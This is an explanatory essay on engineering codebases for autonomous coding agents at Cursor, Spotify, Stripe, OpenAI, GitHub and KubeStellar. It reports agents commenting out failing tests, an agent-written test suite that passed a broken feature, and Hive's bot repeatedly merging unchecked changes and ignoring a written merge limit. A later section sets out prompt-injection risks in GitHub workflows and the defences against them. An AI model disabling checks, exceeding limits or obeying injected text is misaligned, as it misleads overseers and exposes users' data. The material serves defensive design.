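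A codebase can have a low, steady rate of compile errors and still be poorly structured, because a compiler checks whether the parts of a program fit together, not whether anyone could rearrange them later. Lin's handoffs let agents report concerns about the design, but once the system no longer had a judge or an integrator, no agent was responsible for assessing the design as a whole.

It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed. Later in January, embedding-shapes used a single agent to build a basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. Willison found that it displayed a blog almost correctly (*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, 2026). The two projects are not equivalent, because FastRender attempted more, including its own JavaScript engine. Still, one person steering one agent got a usable result for a tiny fraction of the millions of dollars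 that Software Improvement Group estimates the swarm would have cost at list prices.

By July, Lin conceded in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software". By then, a redesigned swarm had taken on the task of rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database, from its documentation. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the new swarm reached 1,000 commits a second, too many for Git, the standard version control software.

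### Reasons to keep the machinery outside

An outside system gives a company one place to set permissions for many repositories. Stripe's agents get their tools from a central server called Toolshed, which has nearly 500 tools and gives each kind of agent a small selection. If a tool turned out to be dangerous, Stripe could withdraw it from every agent at once instead of editing settings in each repository. Central control also makes large changes quicker. Spotify's latest Java migration across its backend services took three days, and the fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* estimates that Honk saved one team ten weeks of engineering work when it moved thousands of users of a dataset to a new version. But a bad central setting would cause the same fault in many unrelated programs on the same day.

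An agent that works only on the program's repository also can't rewrite its own harness. Spotify's agent can edit files and call the verifiers, but a separate system uploads its code and talks to users. Ona likewise recommends limiting agents through their machines and logins instead of relying on prompts. This separation also protects the means of stopping an agent, which an agent that could edit its harness might disable. Lin told Willison that once the browser swarm had started, nobody could steer it and the only option was to stop it.

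This protection covers the harness but not the tests, which are usually in the codebase. Spotify's agents commented out failing tests without changing Honk itself. Running the checks on a separate system, as Spotify now does, would not solve this alone, because that system would run only the tests that were left. A change that makes a failing build pass while reducing the number of active tests is a warning sign.

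The third advantage is that a company can replace the agent or the model without changing its programs. Spotify built a small command-line tool that passes instructions to whichever agent it currently uses, and the company has swapped parts several times without its engineers having to handle the details. Cursor switched from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's during the browser project. Both companies could do this easily because they own the layer around the model. A company that rents that layer may have to rebuild its triggers and permissions to change vendors.

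### What outside control costs

Much of what the agents need to know may exist only in prompts or in the operator's head. Lin judged in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a first account of the browser project, that the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. Lin wanted a browser built from scratch but never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. The agents brought in Taffy, an existing library for arranging items on a page, and one agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine as a stopgap because other agents had not finished theirs. Another vague instruction, to implement the web's specifications, led agents to work deep into features that hardly anyone uses.

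Lin corrected the first problem in a later run by listing the forbidden libraries. But if that list stays in the operator's prompt, the next team to work on the code won't have it. Signs of this failure include agents repeating a mistake that someone already corrected, or results getting worse after a different person takes over the prompts. Stripe avoids some of this by storing guidance in its codebase, in instruction files that minions, Cursor and Claude Code can all use.

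Outside rules are not versioned with the code, so the repositories that Honk changes may contain no trace of Spotify's decision to remove the judge. Restoring last year's version of a program would not restore last year's prompt, model or checks. The same request can produce a different result a month later, with nothing in the repository to explain why. After a faulty change, an investigator may be unable to establish which checks it went through. Spotify saves logs and detailed traces of its agents' runs, and Stripe's engineers can look up what a minion did and decided. Such records can supply the missing information if the company keeps them for as long as the code and links each run's record to the resulting commit.

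Depending on a vendor can affect the quality of the work. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Caucus V1*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the main tool on a software project for two months, seemed to get worse. Simple edits that it used to finish in one pass now took several prompts, came back half-finished or failed basic CI checks. This is one developer's impression, and the project itself may have become harder to work on. To help tell these explanations apart, a team can save a few old tasks with the code as it was then and give them to the agent again. If the agent now fails tasks it used to complete, the model or the harness has probably changed. Meiklejohn responded by using Cursor's own model more, which was simple because Cursor offers several models.

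Vendors can also change how they charge. In June 2025 Cursor replaced the limit of 500 requests a month on its $20 plan with an allowance based on computing costs. Some customers ran up large charges before they understood the new terms, and Cursor offered refunds. Willison pointed out that expensive subscriptions also tie developers to one tool, because few can justify two at $200 a month each. Buntz notes that Cursor has paid OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for models while competing with their coding agents, so a customer's costs may depend on a company it has no contract with.

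Cursor's newer products could deepen this dependence. In September 2026 it launched Projects, in which a coordinating agent directs up to thousands of others and does recurring work unprompted. According to Lindh's *Introducing Projects*, the coordinating agent maintains context over months of work. A team should then not have to explain its aims again for every task, but the vendor's service may come to hold the fullest account of why the code is the way it is. Before relying on the service, a team should try to export that context and give it to another agent along with the code. If the second agent can't carry on the work, cancelling the subscription would mean losing both the tool and the context needed to continue.

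## Writing the rules of development into the codebase

A team can avoid losing that context by moving what people know, want and forbid out of prompts, chat threads and memory and into files in the repository, where any agent will find it. This is the first step from outside-driven to built-in development. Some of these files are prose for agents to read, and others are checks that run automatically on every proposed change. An agent may ignore prose but can't ignore a required check, so the team has to decide whether to write each rule as prose, enforce it with a check, or leave the matter to a person.

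### An empty repository and no hand-written code

The fullest account of this step comes from an OpenAI team that had Codex write its product. Lopopolo reported in February 2026 that the team made its first commit to an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex, running on GPT-5 and guided by a few existing templates, produced the initial files, including AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to work in the repository. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, including documentation and internal tools as well as the product. The team, which began with three engineers, had directed Codex through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product, and some outsiders tested it.

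The ban on hand-written code was meant to force Lopopolo to get the job done through an agent. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview published in April, he explains that OpenAI wants to supply businesses with agents that can do everything an engineer does.

For the first month and a half, the work was about ten times slower than if Lopopolo had done it by hand. According to the February article, this was because the repository lacked the tools and structure that Codex needed. In the interview, Lopopolo adds that the earliest model often could not put a whole feature together. When Codex failed, the engineers split the task into smaller pieces, asked what was missing, and had Codex build the missing tool, check or document, rather than telling it to try harder or fixing the code themselves.

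Lopopolo estimates that building the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand to compare, and OpenAI released better models while the team was improving the repository, so it is hard to say how much the written rules contributed. Figures from the interview suggest that the models mattered a great deal. In late December, each engineer was getting about 3.5 pull requests merged a day. In January, the team came back from the holidays to a new model, GPT-5.2, and the rate rose to between five and ten, although nobody had worked on the repository in the meantime.

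### A map instead of a manual

The team first tried putting all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md, which Lopopolo says failed for four reasons. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long file leaves less room for the task and the code. When the file marked everything as important, Codex tended to imitate nearby code instead of looking for the rule that applied. People stopped updating the file, and agents couldn't tell which rules were still in force. One long block of prose was also hard to check automatically for gaps or outdated passages.

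The team replaced it with an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents. Every agent starts with this file and follows its pointers into a folder of documents. The folder holds product specifications, rules on security and reliability, a file of quality grades for each part of the product, and design decisions, each marked as verified or not. An agent that is fixing a login screen can open the security rules and leave the rest alone. One document lists the team's members, its first customers and its aims for the next twelve months, because Lopopolo thinks an engineer who knew these things would build the software differently.

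Smaller files were also easier to maintain by machine. CI checks confirm that the documents are up to date, link to one another and follow the agreed structure. An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. A simple check can find a broken link, but deciding whether a paragraph still describes the program accurately takes judgement, and an agent can get that wrong.

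A second team had the same trouble with long files. *Reflecting on harness engineering*, a practitioner's note, describes an instruction file that grew past 500 lines. Agents began to ignore the rules in the middle, even simple ones such as which of the team's own functions to use for errors. Neither team compared long and short files on the same tasks, so 100 lines is only a sensible starting point.

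OpenAI's team also keeps its plans in the repository. The agent makes a brief plan for a small change and then discards it, but for a complicated change it writes an "execution plan" and commits it with a log of progress and decisions. An agent that takes over the work the next day remembers nothing of the earlier session, but it can read the plan and carry on. The plan can also help investigators understand what an agent was trying to do when it made a change that later caused trouble, though they would need to compare it with the code because it is the agent's own account.

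### Rules that a program enforces

Because documents alone did not keep a million lines of agent-written code coherent, the team divided each area of the product, such as its settings, into a fixed series of layers, from data definitions to screens. Code may depend on other layers in one direction only. Under such a rule, for example, code that stores data can't call code that draws the screen, so an agent can redesign the screen without breaking the storage. Every area gets shared features, such as login, through a single approved interface.

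The OpenAI team enforces these rules with linters, which are programs that scan code for forbidden patterns without running it. The linters also check things like how data types are named and how large a file is. Their most unusual feature is that their error messages explain how to fix the fault, whereas a typical linter reports only which line broke which rule. The agent reads the message as soon as its change fails, so it gets the instruction when it needs it. The rule can then be left out of AGENTS.md, where the agent would have to read it even on the many tasks where it doesn't apply.

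In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo describes how a rule gets into the repository. Suppose an alarm goes off because the program waited too long for another service to reply. Lopopolo asks Codex to add a time limit to that request and to amend the reliability document to require one for every such request. The amendment should prevent the same fault in other requests. If agents keep omitting the time limit, the team can turn the requirement into a linter rule with an error message such as "This request has no time limit. Use the shared request function, which sets one."

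The team tries to enforce only what matters. It requires the program to check the form of any data from outside, but leaves the choice of method to Codex. Lopopolo compares this to running a large engineering organisation, which sets firm boundaries between teams and lets each team work as it likes within them. The boundaries in the code are stricter than a small team would normally want. According to the interview, the team of seven has about 500 separate packages of code, because each person directs so many agents that they would otherwise get in one another's way.

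An interviewer reasonably objected that a rule saved in the repository applies everywhere, including in cases its author never thought of. Lopopolo replied that the prompts allow agents to push back. That helps with rules written in prose and with reviewers' comments, but a linter rejects code regardless of the agent's reasons. A team that turns a rule into a check therefore needs a way to grant and record exceptions, or agents will write awkward code to get past the check.

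Rules can also become tied to a particular model. Codex used to wait while the product built. After an update let it start slow commands and carry on with other work, it became less likely to wait, so the team reworked its whole build system to finish builds in under a minute. The rules in a repository would survive a change of model, as the earlier test of location showed, but some may no longer suit the agent that has to follow them.

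### The Friday clean-ups

Agents imitate the code they find, including bad code. If one agent writes a clumsy function for handling dates, the next may copy it, and soon the clumsy version looks like the house style. This is a form of drift, the gradual decline of a codebase that no single change reveals. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop" by hand, but they could not keep pace with the agents.

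They then wrote a set of "golden principles" in the repository. For example, agents must use shared functions instead of writing their own versions, and they must not guess the form of incoming data. Background agents now regularly search the code for violations, update the quality grades and open small pull requests to fix the problems they find. According to Lopopolo, most of these pull requests take less than a minute to review and can then merge automatically.

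Lopopolo compares the process to paying off a high-interest debt in small instalments. The comparison holds for faults that someone has already noticed and described. A clean-up agent that checks the code against written principles will not find a weakness that no principle covers, and people who no longer spend their Fridays working on the code have fewer chances to notice one. The article gives no figures on whether code quality rose or fell after the agents took over.

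The team also kept its merge gates to a minimum, with agents handling nearly all the review. Lopopolo argues that when so many changes are arriving, correcting mistakes afterwards causes less delay than holding everything up. Lopopolo concedes that this policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes slowly.

### How far the result carries

Lopopolo warns against assuming that other codebases would get the same results "without similar investment", and admits that the team doesn't know how well the architecture of an entirely agent-written system will hold up over several years. In the interview, Lopopolo adds that the repository was new, so the agents never had to work around old decisions made by other people.

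Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, discussed the article on Martin Fowler's website. Böckeler doubts that adding such rules to an old codebase would always be worth the effort, and compares it to running a code-analysis tool on a program that has never had one and "drowning in alerts". Böckeler also notes that the measures in the article protect the internal quality of the code, and finds no explanation of how the team verifies that the product does what it should. That criticism is a little harsh, because Codex can start the product, reproduce a bug and record a video of the repaired version. But a video of one repair doesn't show that everything else still works, and the article doesn't report how many bugs reached users. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

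However, Lopopolo told Latent Space that readers had given the article to a coding agent, asked it to rebuild their own repositories along the same lines, and found this "wildly effective". These accounts are second-hand and describe early success. Setting up the files is also easier than finding out which rules the agents need, which took the OpenAI team months of failures.

By the time of the interview, most human review happened after a change had merged. Lopopolo looked at a sample of the code to see where agents were struggling, much as the head of a 500-person department might. People still decided when to prepare a release, and a person had to approve a basic trial of the app before it went out to users. The team had also started collecting everyone's Codex session records and running agents over them daily to find ways to improve the shared instructions.

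This speed left the engineers knowing less about their own product. Lopopolo admits to often losing track of the state of the code. Once, a colleague replaced the tool that lets Codex operate the app, and Lopopolo didn't notice because Codex kept working. Written rules had given the agents a shared understanding of the codebase, but the engineers still had to build theirs in a daily 45-minute meeting, held largely to tell one another what had changed.

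Directing so many agents also wore the engineers out. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Une spécification open source pour l’orchestration de Codex*, recall that the decision to do without hand-written code was controversial. In the English version, quoted in OODA Loop's *an open source spec for codex orchestration symphony*, they write that the experiment worked but that switching between tasks became the next bottleneck. Their answer was Symphony, a program that watches a task board such as Linear, assigns an agent to every open task and brings the results to people for review. If a reviewer rejects a change, the team first tries to fix whatever misled the agent, and Symphony then deletes the work and starts again.

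Symphony moves part of the change loop back out of the repository. The team used to list follow-up work in a text file next to the code, but Symphony uses a task board that belongs to another company. OpenAI has published Symphony as a specification with a sample program. It does not intend to maintain Symphony as a product, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*, so a team that adopts it should expect to maintain its own copy.

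### One workflow file, line by line

OpenAI's team designed its own arrangement over several months. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, with their header of settings and their plain-language task, offer a ready-made form for the same idea. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that writes a daily report on a repository. It posts the report as an issue, which is an entry in the repository's public or private list of bugs, requests and notes. The header contains these settings:

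| Line in the file | What it does |
|---|---|
| `on: daily` | Sets the trigger. The workflow runs once a day without anyone asking. |
| `contents: read` | Lets the agent read the repository's files but not change them. |
| `issues: read` and `pull-requests: read` | Let it read issues and proposed changes but not create or edit them. |
| `copilot-requests: write` | Lets the run use GitHub's Copilot model at the organisation's expense. Despite the word "write", it gives no power over the code. |
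| `network: defaults` | Restricts the agent to a standard list of internet addresses. |
| `toolsets: [default]` | Gives the agent the usual tools for looking things up on GitHub. |
| `safe-outputs:` with `create-issue:` | Declares the one thing the workflow may write, which is a new issue. |

The task is written in ordinary English below the settings. The agent must review recent activity and create an issue that covers the last day's changes, any obstacles people have mentioned, progress towards goals and suggested next steps. It must also provide a concise summary. Prose is the right form for these instructions because no program could easily check whether a summary is concise or a suggestion is sensible.

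The workflow creates an issue even though the agent may only read issues. The agent writes down the title and text it wants, and after it has stopped, a separate job with write permission posts them. GitHub calls these declared requests "safe outputs". If the agent also tried to open a pull request, nothing would happen, because the file doesn't declare that output. Another version of GitHub's example narrows the declaration by adding a label to the issue and a fixed prefix to its title, so that people can recognise the agent's reports.

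The file doesn't name a model supplier, so GitHub uses Copilot. It also doesn't set a spending limit, so each run is limited to the default of 1,000 credits, or $10.

GitHub Actions runs the compiled lock file, and GitHub's *Compilation Process* sets out the jobs in it. In the daily report they would run in this order:

1. A preparation job cleans up any text that came with the trigger and checks that the compiled file is still current.
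2. The agent's job reads the repository and saves its requests in a file.
3. A detection job uses an AI model to look through that file for signs of trouble.
4. A writing job posts the issue. If the detection job fails, this one never starts.
5. A final job records what happened, including any errors.

These have to be separate jobs because a job's permissions in GitHub Actions can't change while it runs. If one job did everything, the agent would have write permission, and a misled agent could skip the inspection.

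The compiled file holds the workflow's permissions, but the workflow loads its English instructions from the original file each time it runs. Somebody can therefore change the agent's instructions without compiling anything, and a reviewer who watches only the compiled file would miss the change. Changes to permissions are easier to catch. GitHub's *Safe Update Specification* requires the compiler to compare a workflow with its previous version and warn about new restricted changes, although a developer can skip this with an approval option. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* advises teams to review instructions as carefully as code, and to read the compiled file to see what the workflow can do.

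GitHub announced the general availability of Agentic Workflows on 28 October, after a technical preview in February and the public preview in June, and the workflows are open to every repository on github.com (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). GitHub has not disclosed how many teams use them.

The safeguards are defaults that a team can weaken. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't extend to custom jobs a team adds, or to the agent's own job if the team gives it permission to write. In February GitHub promised that these workflows would never merge pull requests automatically, but it has since added the experimental option that does so. To judge how safe a particular workflow is, a reader has to check its files.

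### When a stranger's text reaches the agent

The OpenAI team's error messages work because a model tends to act on instructions it comes across during a task. Lopopolo describes the team's documents, tests and review agents as material that "prompt injects the agent". The phrase normally refers to an attack in which an outsider writes text that a model will mistake for an instruction from the people it works for.

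The daily report is vulnerable to this. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, and the agent has to read the issues to summarise them. The model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's words as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which to follow. Web pages, proposed changes and files from outside libraries create the same risk. Adding a line to the instruction file that tells the agent to ignore such text may help, but the model receives that line in the same stream.

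GitHub therefore plans for an agent that has already been misled. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. Several of its design choices limit the damage without depending on the agent's judgement:

- The agent has no access to passwords or access keys. Separate programs hold them and pass on the agent's requests, so the agent can't leak them.
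- A firewall blocks internet addresses that are not on the approved list.
- Ordinary programs filter the agent's requests after it has stopped. They enforce limits on type and number, such as three pull requests per run, and can remove web links and secrets from the text.
- Logs at each boundary let investigators reconstruct what the agent did.

The detection job is a weaker protection. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes how the job looks for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code before anything takes effect. It may catch attacks that the fixed filters miss. But it is also a model, and it reads text that the attacker may have shaped, so a clever enough message could mislead both models, whereas it could not override a numerical limit. For outputs that could do real harm, a team can require human approval.

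These layers can't make up for giving an agent too much access. *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, describes a dangerous combination of text from strangers, permission to read other repositories, and a way to publish. An agent with all three could copy private material into a public issue using only the permissions its owner gave it. Removing any one of the three prevents this. The daily report needs strangers' issues and a place to publish, but it doesn't need to read the company's other repositories.

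Even a well-confined agent can be persuaded to write a false or useless report, since it has permission to write reports. Built-in development adds a longer-lasting risk, because if an agent copies a stranger's instruction into one of the repository's documents, every later agent will read it as the team's own rule. By default, GitHub doesn't let an agent edit instruction files, which closes the most direct route. OpenAI's team could not adopt that restriction without giving up much of its method, which relies on agents constantly amending the documents. Its repository is private, so strangers can't post there, but an open-source project that copied the method would be far more exposed.

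### Prose, check or person

Neither company offers a general rule for choosing the form of a rule, but their experience suggests three questions, asked in this order:

1. Could a mistake cause harm that a rollback can't undo, or would the change widen what agents are allowed to do? If so, a person should decide, and a merge gate or a similar barrier should hold the change until they have.
2. If not, can a program tell whether a change breaks the rule? If so, write an automatic check, with an error message that explains the repair.
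3. If neither applies, write the rule as prose, in the document an agent would open for that kind of work, and point to it from the short instruction file.

Applied to Readbetter, the newsletter converter, the questions would give results like these:

| Rule or decision | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages should make sense to someone who has never programmed | Prose | It takes judgement, and a poor message does little harm |
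| Every sample newsletter must produce a valid e-book | Automatic check | The validator gives a clear pass or fail |
| Requests to Amazon need a time limit | Automatic check | A linter can find the ones that lack it |
| An agent may open at most three pull requests per run | Automatic limit outside the agent's control | It has to hold even if someone misleads the agent |
| Whether to loosen the format check | Human decision | It changes what every later change must pass |
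| Whether to resend corrected e-books to customers | Human decision | Nobody can take back a delivered file |

A rule can change form later. If agents keep breaking a written rule that they are known to have read, the team should try to turn it into a check. If a check rejects good changes, or agents write awkward code to satisfy it, the team should narrow it or turn it back into a written rule. Few rules should require a human decision, because people who must approve dozens of trivial changes a day will soon approve the serious ones just as quickly.

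The choice matters most for prohibitions. If Readbetter's agents must never see customers' email addresses, AGENTS.md can explain why, but enforcing the rule requires running the agents on a machine that doesn't hold the addresses.

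## Letting the codebase find, make and accept its own changes

Most of the checks described so far run when somebody proposes a change, but a check can also run on a schedule and start the work itself. KubeStellar Console, the dashboard that Anderson built with coding agents, runs an automated quality check called Auto-QA four times a day. At 02:03 one night, Auto-QA found English text written directly into the code, where the program's translation system couldn't reach it, and opened an issue. By 02:14 the text was fixed. Anderson reports that no person started any of this.

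Such a system needs a measurement, a threshold and a job that acts when the measurement crosses the threshold. All three can be versioned files in the repository. Readbetter, for instance, could convert last week's newsletters every night and open an issue for each e-book that fails the format check. Measurements can also determine which tasks the agents get next, but this is harder to do well.

### One maintainer and a file of acceptance rates

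Anderson began the dashboard in mid-December 2025, working alone with two coding agents. After two weeks of fast progress, each repair started to break other things, and the agents kept editing files unrelated to their task. In an article for CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, Anderson recalls spending more time undoing changes than reviewing them and deciding at one point to scrap the whole approach.

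The first remedy was written guidance, with one guide covering about 90% of Anderson's reasons for rejecting the agents' work. Over the next four weeks, Anderson added 32 nightly test suites on subjects such as accessibility, speed and translation, and raised test coverage (the share of the code that runs during the tests) to 91%. Even with high coverage, tests can run a faulty line without detecting the fault.

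In the same weeks, Anderson set up a file that records how many of the agents' pull requests the project merged and how many it closed in each category of work. The project accepted about 81% of all pull requests over 82 days, and 86% in a later count over 100 days.

The file then began to influence which issues Auto-QA raised. Each category has a weight that determines how much attention Auto-QA gives it. The project had accepted 62% of the accessibility changes, so the system raised that category's weight to 0.93. In a category labelled "operator", the project had merged 11 changes and closed 129 without merging them, a rate of 8%. The system sets the weight of any category below 20% to zero, so Auto-QA stopped raising operator issues, although nobody had decided to drop that work.

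Other scheduled jobs supplied the agents with tasks. One sorted new issues in four repositories every 15 minutes. Another searched the live program's error reports every hour and opened an issue when errors spiked. A weekly job studied merged pull requests and updated Auto-QA's guidance, for example by adding advice to keep changes under 50 lines because the project accepted small changes most often. By spring, an issue a user filed at 2 a.m. could have a tested fix ready for Anderson at 6.

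Some issues needed no fix. In April a user complained that the dashboard marked a cluster of servers as healthy when programs could not start on it. Within ten minutes the system replied that "healthy" describes the servers and their connections, and that the dashboard tracks the programs separately. It could explain this because the tests and documents recorded the design decision. Anderson counts the case as a user's misunderstanding, but a designer might have found the label misleading. An agent that judges complaints against the existing tests and documents will tend to defend the existing design.

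### Whether acceptance rates favour easy work

Anderson takes the operator figures to mean that the system had learned what the maintainer values. They could also mean that the agents found operator tasks too hard, or that Auto-QA described the tasks badly. In either case, users might still have needed the work.

Suppose an operator fix is worth ten times as much to users as an accessibility fix. At an 8% acceptance rate, the average operator attempt is worth 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, compared with 0.62 for an accessibility attempt. The system would have cut the more valuable category. But rejected attempts take time to review, and operator work produced almost 12 rejections for every merge.

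Setting a category's weight to zero also ends its measurement. If agents no longer attempt operator work, its acceptance rate stays at 8% even after a better model arrives that could do it. A team can avoid this by allowing an occasional trial in every blocked category and having a person review a category before its weight reaches zero. The 50-line advice has a similar weakness, because some useful changes are large. In February the project merged a user-requested feature that took 624 new lines.

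The weights probably did limited damage at KubeStellar, since they seem to apply only to issues that Auto-QA raises. Auto-QA created 654 of the project's 5,282 issues in those 100 days, or about one in eight. Users could still report a bug in any category. Such weights could do much more damage in a project that generated most of its own tasks.

### A test that fails at random

Steering by results works only if the tests are reliable. One of the dashboard's tests, which drags an item across the screen, passed about 85% of the time because it sometimes checked the result before an animation had finished. When people run the tests themselves, a random failure is a nuisance and they usually rerun the test, but rerunning it can do harm if the test decides which changes merge.

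With a single try, such a test blocks 15% of good changes. If the team allows three tries and accepts a change that passes any of them, the test blocks only about 0.3% of good changes (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15). But a change that breaks the feature half the time, and so fails half its test runs, has only a 12.5% chance of failing all three tries (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). This means 87.5% of such changes get through, compared with 50% on a single try.

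Other rules have other costs. The figures below assume that one run does not affect the next.

| Rule for accepting a change | Good changes blocked | Half-broken changes let through |
|---|---|---|
| One run, which must pass | 15% | 50% |
| Any one of three runs passes | 0.3% | 87.5% |
| At least two of three runs pass | 6% | 50% |
| All three runs pass | 39% | 12.5% |

None of these rules keeps both kinds of error low. Small amounts of randomness also add up across many tests. If a change has to pass 32 tests, and each passes good code 99% of the time, more than a quarter of good changes will fail at least one.

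In a system like KubeStellar's, a random failure can also distort the choice of future work. If it leads someone to close a good pull request, the acceptance rate for that category of work falls, and the category's weight may fall too.

Anderson spent three days repairing the drag-and-drop test. During a repair like this, a team can run the suspect test 20 times on a version of the program known to work. If the test fails three times, the team should not use it to decide merges, and a person should review the changes it was meant to check.

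### From proposing changes to merging them

For most of these four months, agents proposed changes and Anderson approved them. A bad proposal wasted some of Anderson's time. In the next stage, the highest in Anderson's maturity model, agents merge changes and roll back failures themselves. A bad change then stays in the main version until someone or something detects it.

The second stage relies on Hive, the separate program that wakes and coordinates the agents. In KubeStellar's documented setup, users copy Hive's project settings into a system folder on the machine that runs Hive, so a copy of the dashboard's repository would not include the settings in use.

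Hive gives each agent a role. A scanner looks for work, a reviewer checks changes, an architect works on the design, an outreach agent deals with the project's community, and a supervisor coordinates them. Before starting a task, an agent claims it in a shared ledger, so that two agents don't repair the same bug. An agent that crashes can restart, read the ledger and continue. After three failed attempts at an issue, Hive sets it aside and notifies a person. When more than ten tasks are waiting, Hive pauses the architect and the outreach agent to clear the backlog. On a project that is always this busy, the architect would never run, and the design could deteriorate with no agent responsible for it.

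When Anderson reported on Hive, it had run for about a week. Agents had merged at least 20 pull requests without approval and caused no production incidents. Anderson writes that this "validates" the earlier tests and measurements as sufficient protection, but also concedes that a week is too short to judge long-term behaviour. Twenty merges are also too few to show that the protection is sufficient, because even if one merge in seven caused an incident, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

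The acceptance rate also means something different at this stage. It reflected a person's judgement while Anderson approved each change, but once agents merge whatever passes the checks, it measures how often their changes pass. A team could then raise the rate by loosening the checks.

### Nineteen broken builds in twelve hours

Later results from the same project were much worse. On 12 June 2026 the dashboard's main version stopped building 19 times in 12 hours. KubeStellar's *Strategic Finding* (2026), a report filed by one of Hive's agents, attributes all of these failures to pull requests from Hive's bot. The scanner wrote a fix, which merged without a check that the program still compiled, and the build broke. Hive detected the broken build, opened an issue and wrote another fix, which often broke the build again.

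The project's existing safeguards did not prevent this. The project ran a build check on every change, but a change could merge without passing it. Hive allows three attempts per issue, but each broken build became a new issue. Fully autonomous operation was supposed to include rollback, and restoring the last version that compiled would have given the project a working build, but the report describes one new repair after another.

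The loop also blocked changes from the maintainer. A pull request from Anderson's account waited all day because the main version changed about every 38 minutes, and the pull request had to be updated each time.

Hive's agent recommended that the project stop automatic merging while the build was broken, require a successful build before any merge, limit the number of merges per hour, and wait 30 minutes after each repair. The next morning the project merged a set of files meant to prevent another such loop, one of which specified a maximum of three merges an hour. A second *Strategic Finding* from KubeStellar (2026) reports that within three hours, four of Hive's pull requests merged in two and a half minutes and left four new build failures.

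The new files described a limit, but nothing enforced it. According to the second report, GitHub would block such merges only if an administrator made the checks compulsory on GitHub's settings page. That setting was outside the codebase, and a person had to turn it on.

An AI agent wrote these reports. In the first, it concludes that the main version was broken for more of the day than it worked, but it doesn't support this by giving the length of each failure. A failed build is less serious than a production incident, because a version that doesn't compile usually can't reach users. But the report lists an issue number for every failure and, for nearly every one, the pull request that caused it, so an outsider can check them.

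It is unclear whether the project made its checks compulsory afterwards. Early on 13 June, before the new files arrived, Hive's bot merged a change with 38 of 41 checks passed (KubeStellar, 2026). On 22 June, a change from the scanner was merged through Anderson's GitHub account with 26 of 27 passed, and the program still built (clubanderson, 2026). The failed check may have been optional, and the record doesn't show whether Anderson or an agent was using the account.

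At least one other project has adopted Hive. Project Bluefin, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, says that Hive's agents sort issues, write fixes and review pull requests across all its repositories. It also asks volunteers to let their own agents take tasks from its backlog, at the volunteers' expense. *Contribute to bluefin* lists 26 registered contributors, four of them active. Neither page reports how often the resulting changes fail.

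### An agent in the user's place

The Kitchen Loop finds its work by using the product. Roy ran it for seven weeks in early 2026 on two products from Almanak, a company in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain carry out trades and loans. One is a framework for writing trading strategies, and the other is a platform that looks for market signals. The loop merged 1,094 pull requests, 728 in the framework and 366 in the platform.

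It starts from a list of everything the product claims to support. For the trading framework, this comes to about 1,000 combinations of blockchain, financial service and type of transaction. Each round has six steps:

1. One agent updates the list of waiting tasks.
2. Another picks a combination, writes a small strategy as a customer would, runs it and reports what breaks.
3. The loop turns the report into tickets.
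4. Agents write fixes and tests for the most urgent tickets.
5. Other AI models review the fixes, and the loop merges those that pass.
6. The loop runs regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works.

Early rounds found faults that any customer would have hit. For example, a limit on transaction fees suited one blockchain but blocked every transaction on another. The loop also caught some of its own bad repairs. On the signals platform, an agent added a time limit to a connection that was freezing the program. In the next round, the loop retested the feature, found that the program froze before reaching the new time limit, and reopened the ticket.

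Roy sets the mix of work in advance. About 30% of attempts use a single basic feature, 50% combine several, and 20% try something the product can't yet do. This avoids the problem with KubeStellar's weights, because success at easy tasks doesn't earn them a larger share. But the list covers only what someone thought to include, and it can't show which features matter most to customers. Roy leaves that to people, who spent 30 to 60 minutes a week on it when the loop was running smoothly.

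### Thirty-eight passing tests and a broken feature

One agent wrote a service to try out trading strategies on past prices. All 38 of its unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, passed. They covered things like receiving requests and tracking jobs, but nobody had started the service and sent it a job. The service would have accepted the job and immediately failed, because the agent had never connected the price data or the fee calculations.

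Roy addresses this with tests that the code's author cannot fake. For the trading framework, the loop runs each transaction on a local copy of a real blockchain and compares the account balances before and after. This comparison reveals when a program has transferred the wrong amount, even if the program reports success.

For features in general, the agent that wrote the code must also write a test card with the exact commands to run and the exact output to expect. At least one step must give the product input that it should reject. A second agent then follows the card without seeing the code or the ticket. Roy uses the weakest model available for this second agent, since a stronger one might work out what an unclear instruction meant, and the fault in the card would go unnoticed. Afterwards the loop compares the product's files with the originals and fails the test if the second agent changed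 any.

According to Roy, a card for the trading service would have exposed the fault, because it would have required someone to submit a job and get a finished result. Roy gives no figures for how many faults the procedure catches in practice. The author of the code also writes the card, and may omit a case from both for the same reason.

Roy tests the checks themselves too. On the signals platform, the loop mixes deliberately bad signals with real ones. One type of bad signal is accurate but out of date. For more than 70 rounds the checks caught only a third of these, and a panel of three AI models gave inconsistent results. Fixed rules that listed known stale stories raised the rate to 100%, where it stayed for over 40 rounds. Roy reasonably concludes that fixed rules beat a model's judgement for important checks. But Roy planted the same kinds of bad signal throughout, so the 100% rate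 doesn't show that the rules would catch other kinds of stale news.

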